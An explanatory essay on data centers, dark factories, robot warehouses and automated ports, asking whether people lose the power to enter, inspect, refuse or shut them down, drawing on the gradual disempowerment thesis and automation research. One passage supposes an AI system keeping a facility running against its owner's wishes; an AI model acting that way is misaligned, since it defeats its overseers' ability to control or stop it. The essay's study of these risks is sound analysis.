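# Physical infrastructure built for machines and the gradual loss of human control

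## What is infrastructure built for machines, and how could it weaken human control?

Infrastructure built for machines means buildings and sites whose layout, climate, location and rules follow mainly from what machines need. Data centers and dark factories are the clearest cases. A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people who are mostly somewhere else. The biggest, called hyperscale data centers, usually serve one technology company, and the industry measures their size by power draw, in megawatts or gigawatts. A dark or "lights-out" factory is a factory, or part of one, that can run for long periods with no workers on the production floor. Automated warehouses and container ports are other examples.

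Few people work inside these facilities, which raises the question of whether people could gradually lose four practical powers over them: entry, inspection, refusal and shutdown. Inspection means finding out what the equipment does, what it consumes and whether it is safe. Refusal means a community can turn a facility down or set conditions on it. Someone can have one of these powers without the others. A fire inspector may walk through a computer hall and learn nothing about the software on the machines, while an electricity company can cut the grid supply without entering the building.

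### What machines need from a building

The basic unit of a data center is the server rack, a cabinet that holds an array of computers. Nearly all the electricity that goes into the racks comes out as heat, so the building has to remove heat as fast as the power lines deliver energy. Korecki and Carissimo (2026), in *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre*, give the optimal conditions as 18 to 27 degrees Celsius and 40 to 60 percent humidity. Those figures date from 2011, and equipment has changed since. Many operators cool with water and lose part of it to evaporation. The racks also need network links, without which the data center is useless.

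Operators promise their customers almost no interruptions. In *Data Architectures*, the architect Pestellini Laparelli (2020) puts the standard at 99.9 percent uptime, which allows less than nine hours of outage a year. To meet it, companies install duplicate cooling and diesel generators, and some build a second, identical building next to the first. This equipment is there to keep customers happy, but it also affects shutdown, because a site with its own generators keeps running after somebody cuts the grid connection, at least until the fuel runs out.

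In *Machine Landscapes* (2019), an issue of the magazine *Architectural Design* about buildings for machines, the architecture scholar Jesse LeCavalier describes Amazon warehouses where low, wheeled robots slide under shelving units, lift them slightly and carry them to human pickers. The robots navigate by scanning a grid of barcodes on the floor, and each carries a small light to scan by, so the storage area can stay dark. Amazon keeps people out of this area, where they would be obstacles to the robots. LeCavalier calls such an area a "human exclusion zone".

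Data centers are still partly designed for people. Pestellini Laparelli writes that their aisles are sized for the human body, and their lights installed, because engineers have to reach the hardware a few times a year. Servers can run in rooms as hot as 45 degrees, he writes, but operators generally use a lot of energy to keep the temperature bearable for humans. A company that didn't need to send people inside could save that energy.

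Liam Young, the architect who edited *Machine Landscapes*, calls this kind of building "architecture without people". His introduction describes a tour of Facebook's data center in Prineville, Oregon, where the visitors switched off the lights as they left each room because nobody remained inside. Young exaggerates when he calls the most significant spaces in the world entirely empty, since technicians walk the aisles in his own account and pickers work at the edge of the robots' zone in LeCavalier's. "These sites are not warning signs," Young writes, and he sees opportunities in people being able to stay away. He has a point, because some of these rooms hold toxic air or fast-moving machinery, and workers are safer outside them.

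### Fitting the world to the machine

The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the term "enveloping" for adapting surroundings so that machines of limited ability can work in them. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, extended the idea to the robot's wider surroundings. His usual example is the dishwasher, a closed box in which a few simple actions are enough to clean plates, so manufacturers don't have to build a robot that scrubs them at a sink as a person would. Another philosopher, Robbins (2019), notes in *AI and the path to envelopment* that a robot at the sink would have to know that an abrasive brush ruins a nonstick pan and might mistake a tablet computer for a plate, problems that don't arise inside the dishwasher.

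Engineers also build artificial environments around industrial robots rather than releasing them into the world to build cars, as Floridi wrote in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016). For a long time, such environments did not extend beyond the factory wall or the kitchen counter. Floridi claims that they have since spread to streets, offices and homes, and that the trend is cumulative because every sensor, tag and machine-readable document makes the next machine easier to install. He cites Winston Churchill's remark that we shape our buildings and they then shape us.

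Floridi warned that technologies might shape our physical surroundings and then "constrain us to adjust to them", because that is the best or only way to make things work. Two years later, *Enveloping the World* (Floridi, 2013) left open whether the technologies would empower people or force them to adapt. A container terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, which the writer Geoff Manaugh visited for *Machine Landscapes*, shows what adjusting can look like. Truck drivers there must climb out of their cabs and stand on a pressure-sensitive pad. The automated cranes will not move until the sensors register roughly the weight of a driver. The pad may well save lives, but it also requires drivers to adjust to the machines before the port will serve them.

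Floridi wrote these pieces when AI was far weaker than it is now, and he wrongly expected it to stay weak for the foreseeable future. His point about buildings still holds, though more capable AI complicates it. A machine of limited ability needs a carefully prepared room, but a more capable one needs less preparation and might work perfectly well in a room built for people.

Floridi uses the idea of an envelope to explain what makes a machine succeed, while Robbins uses it to explain what makes a machine acceptable. Nobody can say exactly why a modern machine-learning system reaches a given decision, so many writers demand systems that explain themselves. Robbins thinks this is often the wrong demand, since some systems are useful precisely because they do not reason as people do. He would let the inner workings stay opaque if the machine were enclosed and people knew its training data,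 inputs, function, outputs and boundaries.

Robbins applies this test to several cases. A program that classifies moles takes a photograph and returns one of two answers, malignant or not, so a doctor can judge how far to rely on it without knowing how it decides. Even if AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, received video from security cameras all over the world, it would still only produce legal moves, which are harmless. A machine that swings hammers and spins blades is tolerable only inside a protected arena. Driverless cars fail the test because almost anything can happen on a road, the car's outputs can kill, and a proper envelope would mean banning pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers from the street. Robbins concludes that it would be unethical to use a machine if its envelope is impossible or too burdensome to create.

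So a wall around machines can protect people, and a dark factory full of fast robot arms is much closer to the arena than to the street. But Robbins concedes that an envelope can be unethical, and he wants people to know in advance what a machine would require of its surroundings so that they can refuse it if they think it is not worth it. That kind of refusal depends on inspection. If only the owner knows what the machines take in and put out, the public lacks the knowledge that was supposed to justify the wall.

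The other limit is specific to data centers. Their walls enclose the hardware, but the outputs leave by cable. Korecki and Carissimo stress that a data center's location does almost nothing to restrict its reach. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, can act on computers a continent away from the building it runs in. By Robbins's standard, the boundary that matters for such a system is mostly virtual, and the building's walls do not provide it.

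### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Enveloping explains why people might have to adapt to machines, but not why they would lose power by adapting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the main source on that question. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace them, without a sudden takeover or a plot by the machines. This could happen even if every AI system did just what its owner asked, because the loss would come from the combined effect of many reasonable decisions to replace a person with a machine.

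The thesis depends on a distinction between explicit and implicit control. People exercise explicit control deliberately, by voting, regulating, boycotting companies or going on strike. Implicit control comes from the fact that economies and states cannot function without human work and cooperation. A government that needs soldiers cannot treat their families too badly, and the soldiers may refuse an order. If it relies on income tax, it also has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. They compare the future they fear with rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and therefore depend less on their citizens.

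Labor has received about 60 percent of national output in the United States for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of that output, so people both produce and buy most of what the economy makes. If AI takes over the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want. Competition drives this change because firms that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that don't. Attempts to repair one system can also strain another. For example, a state that supports citizens who no longer earn wages gains power over them when it needs them least.

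Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps richer than today, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Nearly all economic activity might end up serving AI operations, and one of their examples is the construction of vast computing infrastructure. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs although the economy is ostensibly wealthy. AI systems might outcompete people for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable even as total output rises. If machines can use an acre or a kilowatt-hour more profitably than people can, there will be economic pressure to move it away from human purposes. A growing economy of robots would intensify this competition, although people who owned the robots might still direct what they do.

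Korecki and Carissimo describe a contest of this kind as already happening. They write that data centers compete with plants for space, water and sunlight, and with people for water and energy, and they mention the cornfields of Virginia. This only partly resembles the forecast, because the companies buying land and power today are run by people and their customers are mostly people. A farmer who loses a field to one of these companies loses it in the same way that farmers have lost fields to shopping malls.

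*Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument about incentives, supported by historical comparisons but no measurements of its own. It starts from the claim that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and offers little defense of this beyond a footnote that softens it. It does propose ways to measure a loss of influence, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make or how complex legislation becomes. None of its proposed measures concerns who can get into a building or turn it off.

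### The argument about buildings

Someone who wanted to extend the thesis to physical places could put the case like this:

1. Competition favors facilities designed to run without people.
2. A facility without people has no workers inside who could notice a problem, report it, strike over it or refuse an order.
3. Secrecy and remote siting weaken outside inspection and local control.
4. Buildings and the power lines that feed them last a long time, so a design that leaves people out is hard to undo.

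If all four hold, people could lose the power to enter, inspect, refuse or shut down this infrastructure without anyone deciding that they should. Floridi, Robbins, Young, Pestellini Laparelli, and Kulveit and colleagues each make only part of this argument. The full version is a reconstruction, and some of its parts are much better supported than others.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes organizations to replace people with AI, partly because AI is faster and costs less, and partly because of a gap in regulation. Employers have to deal with minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions, while operators of AI systems face few equivalents. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a related mechanism in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), where institutions come to see human judgment as an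 expensive bottleneck and rationally remove it. Both works are about labor and decisions. Applying their arguments to the design of buildings is an inference, though a natural one, since operators spend money keeping machine rooms bearable for the engineers who occasionally enter them.

The argument would be weaker if owners of new facilities repeatedly chose to keep people when they were free to leave them out, for example because a technician costs less than a building that repairs itself. Factories that automated fully and then brought workers back would be even stronger evidence against it. The spread of robots capable enough to work in ordinary buildings would also count against it, because competition might still remove the workers, but the buildings would keep doors, stairs and light switches that people can use.

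**Absent workers.** This premise has the best historical support. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal helped make modern democracy possible. A coal economy needed many workers, and, as Columbia News summarizes his view, they had power because a general strike could shut down the entire system. Oil needed fewer workers. Energy Transition's *How coal and oil impact democracy differently* (2017) quotes Mitchell as saying that the pipeline originated in Pennsylvania in the 1860s "to circumvent the wage demands of the teamsters" who hauled barrels to the railroad in horse-drawn wagons. Once a pipeline carried the oil, the teamsters lost the leverage they had from hauling it.

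Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about the future when they say that unions lose leverage once AI alternatives exist, and that automated security forces would have no one who might refuse an order. The idea that workers also notice and report problems is an inference, but a fairly safe one. A person on a factory floor can smell smoke or spot a falsified logbook without being asked to look for it, whereas a sensor records only what it was installed to record and sends the result to its owner.

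Yet Mitchell's history also shows how the premise could fail. He argues in *Carbon democracy* that concentrating and controlling energy flows could open democratic possibilities as well as close them. Coal workers' strength depended on their position in the energy supply as well as their numbers. A data center concentrates an enormous flow of electricity and computation in one place, and some people still work along that flow, in power stations, in substations and on the crews that replace failed parts. If a few dozen of them went on strike and stopped a very large site, that would be strong evidence against the premise. So would a steady supply of safety reports from remote operators and visiting contractors.

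There is less support for the idea that secrecy and distance weaken human control. Pestellini Laparelli contrasts anonymous, impenetrable data centers with the open, glassy headquarters of the same companies, and even claims that the network is not accountable because its architecture stays invisible. But his starting example is a set of eight AT&T buildings that the US National Security Agency used for surveillance, which are windowless blocks in the middle of American cities. They show that what happens inside a building can stay secret even when thousands of people walk past it every day, but they aren't evidence about remoteness. Young explains the choice of rural Oregon by cool air, cheap hydropower and tax incentives. Companies that go there for the electricity may end up far from inspectors and journalists, but that is a side effect, and it is an inference that this weakens local control.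 A small town may have little expertise and a great need for tax revenue, but one angry public meeting may also be enough to decide the matter there.

The premise is wrong or at least exaggerated if residents generally learn a project's owner, power draw and water use before their officials vote, and if inspectors can enter these buildings on the same terms as any other industrial plant. Local governments that refuse projects are also evidence against it. Pestellini Laparelli himself reports that in July 2019 Amsterdam temporarily stopped issuing permits for new data centers because of concerns about land and energy. Amsterdam had 63 data centers at the time and is neither small nor remote, so it is a better test of the claim about refusal than of the claim about distance.

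**Permanence.** The premise that long-lived construction locks in a loss of control is an inference that none of these authors makes, and it looks like the weakest of the four. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss they fear effectively irreversible, but their reason is that loss of control in the economy, culture or the state would spread to the others, not that buildings last a long time. Floridi comes closer when he calls enveloping cumulative, but he does not say that it cannot be reversed. Korecki and Carissimo note that operators replace the components of a data center one by one as they wear out, often with better ones. These replacements give the owner regular chances to put back a control panel, a camera or a wider aisle.

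Any general-purpose computer can run any program, so one data center can take over the work of another. This makes each building less permanent, because nobody has to keep it for lack of an alternative. It also makes a local shutdown less effective, because the owner can move the work to another state. Cheap conversions, early demolitions and closures that customers barely notice would all be evidence against permanence. If nobody dared to close the facilities, that would more likely be because people depend on their services than because of the physical structures.

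The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that explicit control won't make up for the loss of implicit control. A legislature can require doors, manual switches and rights of inspection in a factory without workers, just as it can in one with workers. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that explicit control tends to weaken along with implicit control, because a state that no longer depends on its citizens has less reason to listen to them. A county that draws much of its budget from one data center might be a small version of their rentier state. Anyone could check this reasonable suspicion by comparing how such counties treat their largest taxpayer with how they treat everybody else.

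People's control over a dark factory or a data center should be compared with their control over an ordinary steel mill or chemical plant. Outsiders have limited ability to enter or inspect those plants, too. Staffed factories were never open to the neighbors, and many companies with thousands of workers kept dangerous secrets for decades. The clear advantage of an ordinary plant is that its workers can walk out.

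Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a simple notation that helps to locate the argument among others about AI. They write the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, as they admit, so the formula is shorthand. A widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate. Most discussion of AI risk is about growth in the first term. The argument about buildings is about the second: C_control could fall, through locked doors and missing workers, even if the machines became no more capable than they are today. Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that every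 step on a path to lasting disempowerment needs its own evidence, and that delegation alone does not get there as long as people keep real decision rights and the means to reverse course. By that rule, showing that warehouses are empty would establish very little about shutdown.

### Who gains the control that others lose

"Loss of human control" can mean that people lose power to machines or that some people lose it to others. Suppose a company automates a factory, fences it off and dismisses the workforce. The neighbors cannot get in and the union is gone, but the manager can still stop the line from her phone. People still control the factory, but workers and neighbors have lost power to the company. In the same way, the Pennsylvania pipeline shifted power from the teamsters to the owners of the oil. Public officials can also gain power when they sponsor a project and keep its terms from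 residents.

Now suppose the manager wants to stop the line, but hospitals or half the regional economy depend on what it makes. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people can keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it while dependence makes it harder and harder to stop. No machine prevents the manager from using the switch, and the switch works, but using it would do more harm than anyone is willing to accept. Competition can have the same effect. Every manager in an industry might prefer a slower and more closely supervised operation but expect to be driven out of business for choosing it alone. In that case, the managers have lost control without anyone in particular gaining it, which is the condition that Kulveit and colleagues mainly have in mind.

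Finally, an AI system could itself work to keep a facility running against its owner's wishes. This would be a loss of control to machines in the literal sense. Assessing this possibility requires evidence about how AI systems behave, which studies of fences, floor plans or zoning votes cannot provide.

Kulveit and colleagues remark that the existing debate often focuses on the danger that AI will concentrate power in a small group of people, and they ask readers to consider also that power might pass to AI systems at the expense of people generally. Floridi, by contrast, argued in 2016 that humans, not smart machines, are the problem. Most of what is now observable in physical infrastructure fits Floridi's description better. Companies own the buildings, officials approve them, and the people shut out are workers, residents and inspectors. Familiar remedies exist for this, such as disclosure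 rules, labor law and rights of entry, but they would do little against a system that resisted its own operators.

The two kinds of loss may still be connected. An owner who removes the workers also removes the people who know how the plant behaves and could run it by hand or take it out of service safely. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* describes a similar sequence in institutions, where delegation erodes human skills until people can no longer contest the decisions they delegated. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms stop investing in human abilities as soon as they expect to automate a task, well before the machine arrives. A company could therefore gain power over its workers and neighbors for years before it tried to intervene and found that it no longer employed anyone who knew how to do so.

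## How far have people been removed from automated factories, warehouses and ports?

Companies have removed people from particular rooms and yards far more thoroughly than from whole sites. The dark factory in a Wall Street Journal video about a Chinese car plant, for example, is only "an area of the plant", and the rest may be brightly lit and full of workers. To judge how much control people have lost at a site, it helps to know what runs unattended, who still works there and where they sit.

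### Factories

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened a phone factory in Beijing's Changping district in July 2024, and it has become one of the best-known dark factories in the world. New Atlas quoted Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, as saying that it had 11 production lines and that "100% of the key processes are automated". By October 2026 the Indian businessman Harsh Goenka had written on X that the factory had no workers on the floor, no lights and no breaks, and made a phone every second. *'So much to learn from China!' Harsh Goenka reacts* (2026), a news item about his post, also includes Xiaomi's statement that the factory runs around the clock without production workers on the shop floor.

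Other figures from the company don't fit that picture. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* reports that 81 percent of the production line is automated and mentions people who supervise and maintain the machines. The stated capacity is 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds even if the lines never stop. Schmidt's *Factory visit at Xiaomi* (February 2026) describes a Beijing line that makes 600 phones an hour with 220 employees. A conventional line needs 450 employees to make 300 an hour, so output per employee in Beijing is about four times as high. Some of the Beijing employees work in a clean room, cleaning camera lenses under a microscope.

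Schmidt went at Xiaomi's invitation, got his numbers from the company and was not allowed to take photographs. He doesn't say which of Xiaomi's Beijing factories he saw, but the line had the same 81 percent automation figure. If that percentage counts steps, around 40 of the more than 200 steps in making a phone still need a person.

Shenyang Machine Tool, a state-owned manufacturer in northeastern China, has converted three workshops into dark factories. In one of them, more than ten huge machining centers cut metal parts through the night while carts on rails deliver the workpieces and take them away for cleaning and inspection. The night inspector sits in a monitoring room at the side of the hall and watches temperatures, spindle readings and power use on a screen (邹, 2026, *市场最前沿·工厂探“新”丨老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践*). A worker there used to mind only one or two machines and load them by hand. Managers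 say that productivity has risen by 50 percent. An earlier report, *探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026), says the company uses AI to detect smoking in key areas, which suggests that people still enter them.

The operators have moved further away at the Guanbaoshan ore plant, which belongs to the steel group Ansteel. Two ball mills, rotating drums in which steel balls crush the ore, run in a hall with inspection robots and cleaning robots. 武 and 洪 report that the staff sit in a control center two kilometers away and can run the whole process from there. If that is accurate, the operators no longer work in the hall but still control the process. However, they can't smell an overheating bearing, and they would need several minutes to reach a mill that didn't respond to a command.

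All these reports on Shenyang and Guanbaoshan come from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, and rely on what the companies told its reporters. None of them includes a headcount or how often technicians go in. Xinhua's *Inside Xi'an's Smart "Lights-Out" Car Factory* (2026) also gives no staffing figure for the plant it calls "lights-out", which belongs to the carmaker Geely.

China's official statistics don't fill the gap. 武 and 洪 report more than 56,000 basic-level "smart factories", over 9,000 at the advanced level, over 500 at the excellent level and 15 at the leading level. The criteria, which Shanghai's industry commission published in *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件* (SHEITC, 2025), require much less automation than a dark factory has. A basic-level factory has to automate its key production processes, collect its core data in real time and manage production with software. None of the 21 suggested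 performance indicators measures how many people work on the floor. The document mentions removing people from dangerous jobs and, at the leading level, from finance, marketing and similar office work, but it also lists people working alongside robots as a model use of the technology.

Jinding Zinc's new ore plant in Yunnan, in southwestern China, is an advanced-level factory where operators can control 95 percent of the equipment remotely. The pumping stations, the substation and the preparation of chemicals run with nobody at those posts. The company still hired 124 people to run the plant, according to Xinhua's *强信心·走进百企｜峡谷崛起智能新选厂* (2026). They now spend less time on all-night watches and more on maintenance and on judging how the process is going.

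Foreign journalists have visited an entire car plant near Ningbo, China, owned by the Geely brand Zeekr. Buckley (2026), in *We've been inside the Chinese EV factory where robots outnumber people*, found 900 robots and 100 people in the welding hall, where the people mostly did monitoring and maintenance. Over 800 of the site's 1,700 workers were in final assembly. Nissan's plant in Sunderland, England, has roughly the same output and employs more than 6,000 people. A year earlier, AFP's *Foreign carmakers strive for 'China Speed' to stay in race* (2025) had put Zeekr's workforce at about 2,500. The difference may reflect job cuts or a different way of counting.

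Some older plants have come much closer to having no workers. Tilley's *Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future* describes a Fanuc plant in Japan with four workers per shift and a Philips razor plant in the Netherlands with nine production workers. Manufacturing Dive reported in September 2025 that the United States had no fully automated plant yet. One American manufacturer had found a cheaper way to run machines unattended. Its operators start them in the last hour or two of a shift and leave them to work overnight.

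Razors are easier to make without workers than phones or cars, for reasons Singh (2026) explains in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*. Unattended production works best where a machine makes the same part for weeks. Automated cells cope badly when the product mix changes or a clamp drifts out of position, because these situations call for judgment. The owner also has to pay for extra sensors, automatic inspection and a lot of work to connect machines from different decades, and a company with short production runs rarely earns that back.

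Some companies have tried to do without people and failed. In 1985 Roger Smith, the chairman of General Motors, was planning a lights-out "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan. The robots couldn't tell car models apart or put bumpers on properly, and the company eventually closed the factory. Naked Capitalism's *The Economist Wrecks Its Limited Credibility in Article on Dark Factories* (2026) quotes this account from The Economist. A reader's comment there quotes The Information, a technology news site, as reporting that Apple gave up many of its automation projects after its engineers concluded that people assemble iPhones better.

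The blog complains that The Economist left out China, and both failures do predate today's robots. Still, the world had only 177 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024. So far, competition has favored factories with fewer people, but managers have kept people wherever they were cheaper or more reliable than machines. This supports only a weaker form of the first premise of the argument about buildings.

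An automated factory can also be open to outsiders. *New assembly lines are becoming China's unlikeliest tourist draws* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's car factory in Beijing, which used to have high walls and "No Admittance" signs, has let visitors in since November 2024. A tour reveals less than an inspection would, though, because the company decides what visitors see.

### Warehouses

*Human Exclusion Zones* (LeCavalier, 2019) traces the fairly short history of these zones in Amazon's warehouses, from automatically guided vehicles to the drive units of Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012 and later renamed Amazon Robotics.

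Three of Kiva's developers, Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008), explained the system in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*. When an order comes in, software picks a shelf that holds the product and sends a robot to fetch it. One camera on the robot reads the floor markers, and another points up to check that the robot is under the right shelf. The robot carries the shelf to a station at the edge of the field, waits in line until a worker has taken out the product, and then puts the shelf back, often in a different place. Popular shelves therefore end up near the stations, and nobody needs to walk through the field to find products.

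People on the grid would be in the way and in danger, since a robot carrying a heavy shelf could hit them. But people still have to go in when a product falls off a shelf or a robot breaks down. An Amazon executive told the news site TechCrunch in January 2019 that workers used to mark the squares where they would be, so that the software would send robots around them. Amazon then gave workers a belt with a transmitter that makes nearby robots slow down and steer clear. Both methods keep workers safe only if the traffic software works. *ROSA* (2026), a paper on software for robot factories, mentions that Amazon also has operators ready to step in when a robot can't complete an action or reaches a safety-critical state.

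Newer sites need fewer people for the same amount of work. When Amazon opened a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2024, it said the site would employ 2,500 people. Karen Weise of The New York Times reported in October 2025, citing internal documents, that Shreveport had about a quarter fewer workers than it would have needed without the automation, and that Amazon expected the reduction to reach about half within a year. According to the documents, a planned conversion in Stone Mountain, Georgia, might reduce a workforce of roughly 4,000 by as many as 1,200. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy.

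These are still very large workplaces, and the people at the edge of the field could stop the operation by leaving their stations. That hasn't given them much bargaining power. Workers at JFK8, a robotic warehouse on Staten Island, voted for a union in April 2022, but Amazon spent years contesting the result and refusing to negotiate. The robots can't be the main reason, because American employers have long resisted unions in warehouses without robots.

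### Ports

An automated container terminal works much like a robot warehouse, with containers in place of shelves. Quay cranes lift the containers off the ship, and at some terminals their operators sit in a control room instead of a cab. Driverless vehicles, often guided by transponders in the pavement, carry the containers to a fenced yard, where cranes on rails stack them automatically. On the yard's landward side, where truck drivers wait, a remote operator watching by camera may take over to lower a container the last few meters. A mechanic who needs to enter asks the control room to close off part of the yard, and an open gate normally stops the machines behind it. Some people still work by hand, including lashers, who secure the containers on the ship with rods and locks.

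Rotterdam got the first automated container terminal in 1993, but the economic case for automating ports is weaker than that early start suggests. *The future of automated ports* (McKinsey, 2018) found that automation had cut operating costs by 15 to 35 percent, but productivity had fallen by 7 to 15 percent.

Dockworkers have bargained over machines for much longer. In 1960 the West Coast union in the United States let employers mechanize in return for payments into a fund and a guarantee against layoffs. Rotterdam's dockworkers struck for 24 hours in January 2016, when new automated terminals threatened hundreds of jobs, and later that year their union accepted automation in exchange for a promise of no forced layoffs until mid-2020. Employers introduced the machines in both cases.

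The union on the East and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association, has held out for stronger limits on automation. In June 2024 it broke off contract talks after learning that an automatic gate in Mobile, Alabama, was processing trucks without its members. About 45,000 members walked out on October 1 and stopped container traffic from Maine to Texas for three days. They went back to work after being offered a 62 percent raise over six years. The final contract, which runs until September 2030, rules out fully automated terminals and allows new semi-automated equipment only with job guarantees.

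The strike is an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit control. The ships could not unload without the strikers, so the strikers had a say in what the employers were allowed to build. They had to use that power early, because each terminal that runs without them makes the next strike weaker.

It is hard to say how much automation has reduced dock work. Two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have automated, and the union and the employers have each paid for studies of them. The union's study, *Someone Else's Ocean* (Economic Roundtable, 2022), estimated that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year. The employers' study (Nacht and Henry, 2022) found that paid hours at the two terminals had grown by 31.5 percent since 2015, more than twice as fast as at the other terminals there. Both results could be right. An automated terminal may need less labor for each container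 but still add hours by attracting more ships, in which case some of the lost jobs would be at neighboring terminals.

Small groups of workers can also keep considerable power. In October 2025 Rotterdam's lashers, who secure containers on ships, went on strike over pay, and container ships waited for days at some of the most automated terminals in the world. No robot could replace the lashers at short notice. Like Mitchell's coal workers, they had leverage because of their position in the system, and they would lose it if ports automated their work.

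### Injuries and shared floors

Safety is the best reason to keep people away from machines. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths, most of them caused by a stationary robot that struck a worker while moving under its own power. Some of the victims were doing maintenance, which requires a person to go inside the robot's safety fence. *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (Gihleb et al., 2022) compared American regions that had adopted robots at different rates. Regions with one standard deviation more exposure to robots had about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers each year.

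The results from Amazon are less favorable. Will Evans of the news organization Reveal obtained internal records and reported in 2020 that serious injuries were more than 50 percent more common at robotic warehouses than at conventional ones from 2016 to 2019. Workers no longer walked miles between shelves, but stood in one place and handled far more items per hour. Amazon disputed his reading of the data. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that robots were associated with a 40 percent drop in severe injuries and a 77 percent rise in less severe ones.

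The two analyses define severity differently and disagree about the worst injuries, but both are compatible with the fence protecting people from collisions while the pace at the stations wears them out. Amazon could reduce the strain by slowing the pace, without letting anyone into the robot field. Safety therefore justifies the exclusion zone but not the workers' lack of influence over how fast they work next to it.

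Another objection is that the fences are temporary. In 2022 Amazon introduced Proteus, a mobile robot that can move among people. *ROSA* notes that Figure AI has put humanoid robots into BMW's factories. In the second quarter of 2025, nearly a quarter of the robots ordered in North America were collaborative models, which work next to a trained operator, according to Manufacturing Dive. If such robots replace the fenced ones, companies will have less reason to build rooms that people can't enter.

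The objection is right that there may be fewer rooms built only for machines, although fast and heavy machines will probably stay behind fences because a robot near people has to move slowly or carry less. But robots that share floors with people could weaken workers' bargaining power. A Kiva-style warehouse costs a lot to build, which gives workers in an ordinary warehouse some protection. A robot that can use the same aisles and stairs as they do would let the owner replace them one at a time, without rebuilding.

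### The ironies of automation

The people who remain in these places mostly watch screens and deal with what the machines can't. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this job is so difficult in *Ironies of automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people with the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

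Monitoring is hard because people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Taking over also requires practice. Operators who rarely run a process by hand become slower and clumsier at it, and they lose their sense of what the process is doing at the moment. Bainbridge noted that operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant, while someone who responds to an alarm may have to act at once. An automatic controller can also compensate for a developing fault until the fault exceeds what it can correct, so the plant is already in trouble when the operator takes over.

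The fewer routine tasks people do, the harder it is for them to step in. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or having them practice on simulators. She also warned that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

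The night inspector in Shenyang has essentially the job that Bainbridge described. Singh suggests that it won't disappear soon. Many factories have a "digital twin", a computer model fed with live data from the machines, but it often only displays information and cannot control the equipment, so someone has to be on site to read it. *Physical AI* (2026) also says that lights-out operation does not eliminate human work.

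At Jinding Zinc, experienced workers used to judge the ore slurry by eye and adjust the chemicals from memory. An automatic system now makes those adjustments. Xinhua reports that managers hired the operators during construction and had them learn each machine as builders installed it, so they seem to have anticipated part of this loss of skill. One operator filled a notebook with equipment settings so he would be confident about later repairs. This training should work well for the first crew, but people who join in ten years will not have seen the plant built and may never have adjusted the chemicals themselves.

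Remote work could make failures easier or harder to handle. *Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work* (2026) observes that skilled operators still have to work on site because supervision and unusual situations require direct contact with the machines, and proposes technology that would let them do this from anywhere. An operator who covers twenty plants from one control center would see many more failures than an inspector at a single plant, and might be better at handling them. But one operator can't deal with several emergencies at once, and if the network connection fails, there may be no one at the plant who knows what to do.

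### Presence, skill or bargaining power?

Physical presence is a poor measure of control. The operators at Guanbaoshan run a plant from two kilometers away, while thousands of people inside Amazon's warehouses have little influence over the pace of their own work. Presence matters mainly because it lets people do things such as notice a burning smell, maintain their skills through practice and stop work by leaving.

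Loss of skill at these sites is plausible but poorly documented. Bainbridge's argument rests on decades of research on operators and pilots, but nobody seems to have tested whether the staff of a dark factory could run it by hand after five years of watching screens. Owners have good reason to find out, because they would pay for the damage, and they could order regular practice at any time.

Employers have no such reason to preserve their workers' bargaining power, and the loss of that power is the one with the clearest evidence. The power passes to the employers, who still control the machines, so this isn't yet a loss of human control in general. The loss is also uneven. Rotterdam's lashers kept their leverage after the yard around them was automated, and the East Coast dockworkers used theirs to win a ban on full automation. That ban expires with their contract on September 30, 2030,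 and they will have to bargain for it again, possibly with less leverage.

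## Can an AI data center run without people inside?

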